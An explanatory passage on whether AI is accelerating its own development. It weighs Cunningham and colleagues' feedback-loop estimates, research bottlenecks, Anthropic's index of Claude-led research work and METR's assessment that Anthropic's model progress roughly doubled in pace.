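One estimate puts *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so for the loop to sustain itself, research productivity would have to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that requirement.

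The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI was speeding engineers up at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, so the current return may be higher than the average over the whole period.

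The conclusion is sensitive to how fast methods improve. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and each gives a different threshold if research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If Anson Ho's guess, the highest estimate, is right, 9% a point would already be enough. But his guess includes the gains from reasoning training, and developers may have been increasing their research inputs faster by then, which would make *r* smaller. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

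Other industries give some reason to expect a low *r*. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research effort. According to two studies they cite, progress in software and AI methods also does not sustain an acceleration without a further feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

### What could hold it back?

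AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a million AI researchers shared the same chips, most would be waiting for results. They might compensate by choosing experiments better, but the one attempt Cunningham and colleagues describe to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

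Small experiments may also miss the best methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements mattered mainly at large scale, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips might have trouble finding or using them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a lab might get around this problem. In their view, developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected their computing to grow. Researchers who didn't expect that growth would have reason to look for other methods.

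Any part of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace more as the rest gets faster. If AI does 80% of a research project 100 times as fast and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed, the project finishes only 4.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this bottleneck at Anthropic, where people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

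AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training, and some of those can improve only so much. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts improving the other parts too.

METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, which together gave a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave each of six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. They started from a highly optimised record, so the test is better evidence about diminishing returns than about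 what AI can do in a newer area of research.

### Has AI sped up its own development?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on over 90% of it, which can mean doing large parts of a task under close direction.

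Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

Even if the grades are accurate, the index can exaggerate how sudden the change was. Claude's contribution to most tasks could grow steadily and still cross the line from collaborating to leading on many of them within a few months. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company makes progress.

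For that, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

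METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2.

The estimated pace depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across those choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's doubts, that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

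Anthropic's own estimates had been somewhat lower than METR's. Its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz thinks METR's report shows a clear acceleration that outsiders could have missed by looking only at released models.

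Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

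Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A real doubling of research productivity would be enough for a self-sustaining loop, by Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate, if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 index points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers the answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026.

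### Will the speed-up continue?

A doubled pace is a big change, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of chips and people, and Anthropic's supply was growing. AI could also double the pace once and never increase it again. Anthropic would then gain an extra year of progress every year compared with its old trend.

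In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

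METR saw no evidence of an important bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident. Two members of Cunningham's team had also said, in a July note for METR (2026), that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation puts the loop below the threshold on average over the past, while METR's study covers a more recent period in which AI was contributing more. The two results are therefore compatible, and the loop may be getting close to the threshold.

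### More capacity or better learning?

AI research can also increase raw capacity, because a better model earns more money, which buys more chips to train an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't seem to have come from this loop, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

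That leaves the learning process, which here includes training methods and data. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish more efficient training from a change in what models keep. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they made progress mainly with AI's help and that AI was not yet making major contributions alone. This looks like people and AI adding more each year to the knowledge the company already kept. It looks less like the start of culture as Pope describes it, when learning that used to disappear began to last.

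Pope's second route would more directly change what models learn from, but none of these measurements isolates it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design better reinforcement learning tasks, which would be a modest version of this route.

They also warn that the loop might improve only narrow capabilities. An AI could get much better at writing efficient code and raising benchmark scores, and so speed up its own development, while improving little at work that is harder to check. But they say a narrow gain could quickly become a broad one if, for example, the system was trying to raise a benchmark score and discovered a method of continual learning that needs very few examples, which would change what models retain.
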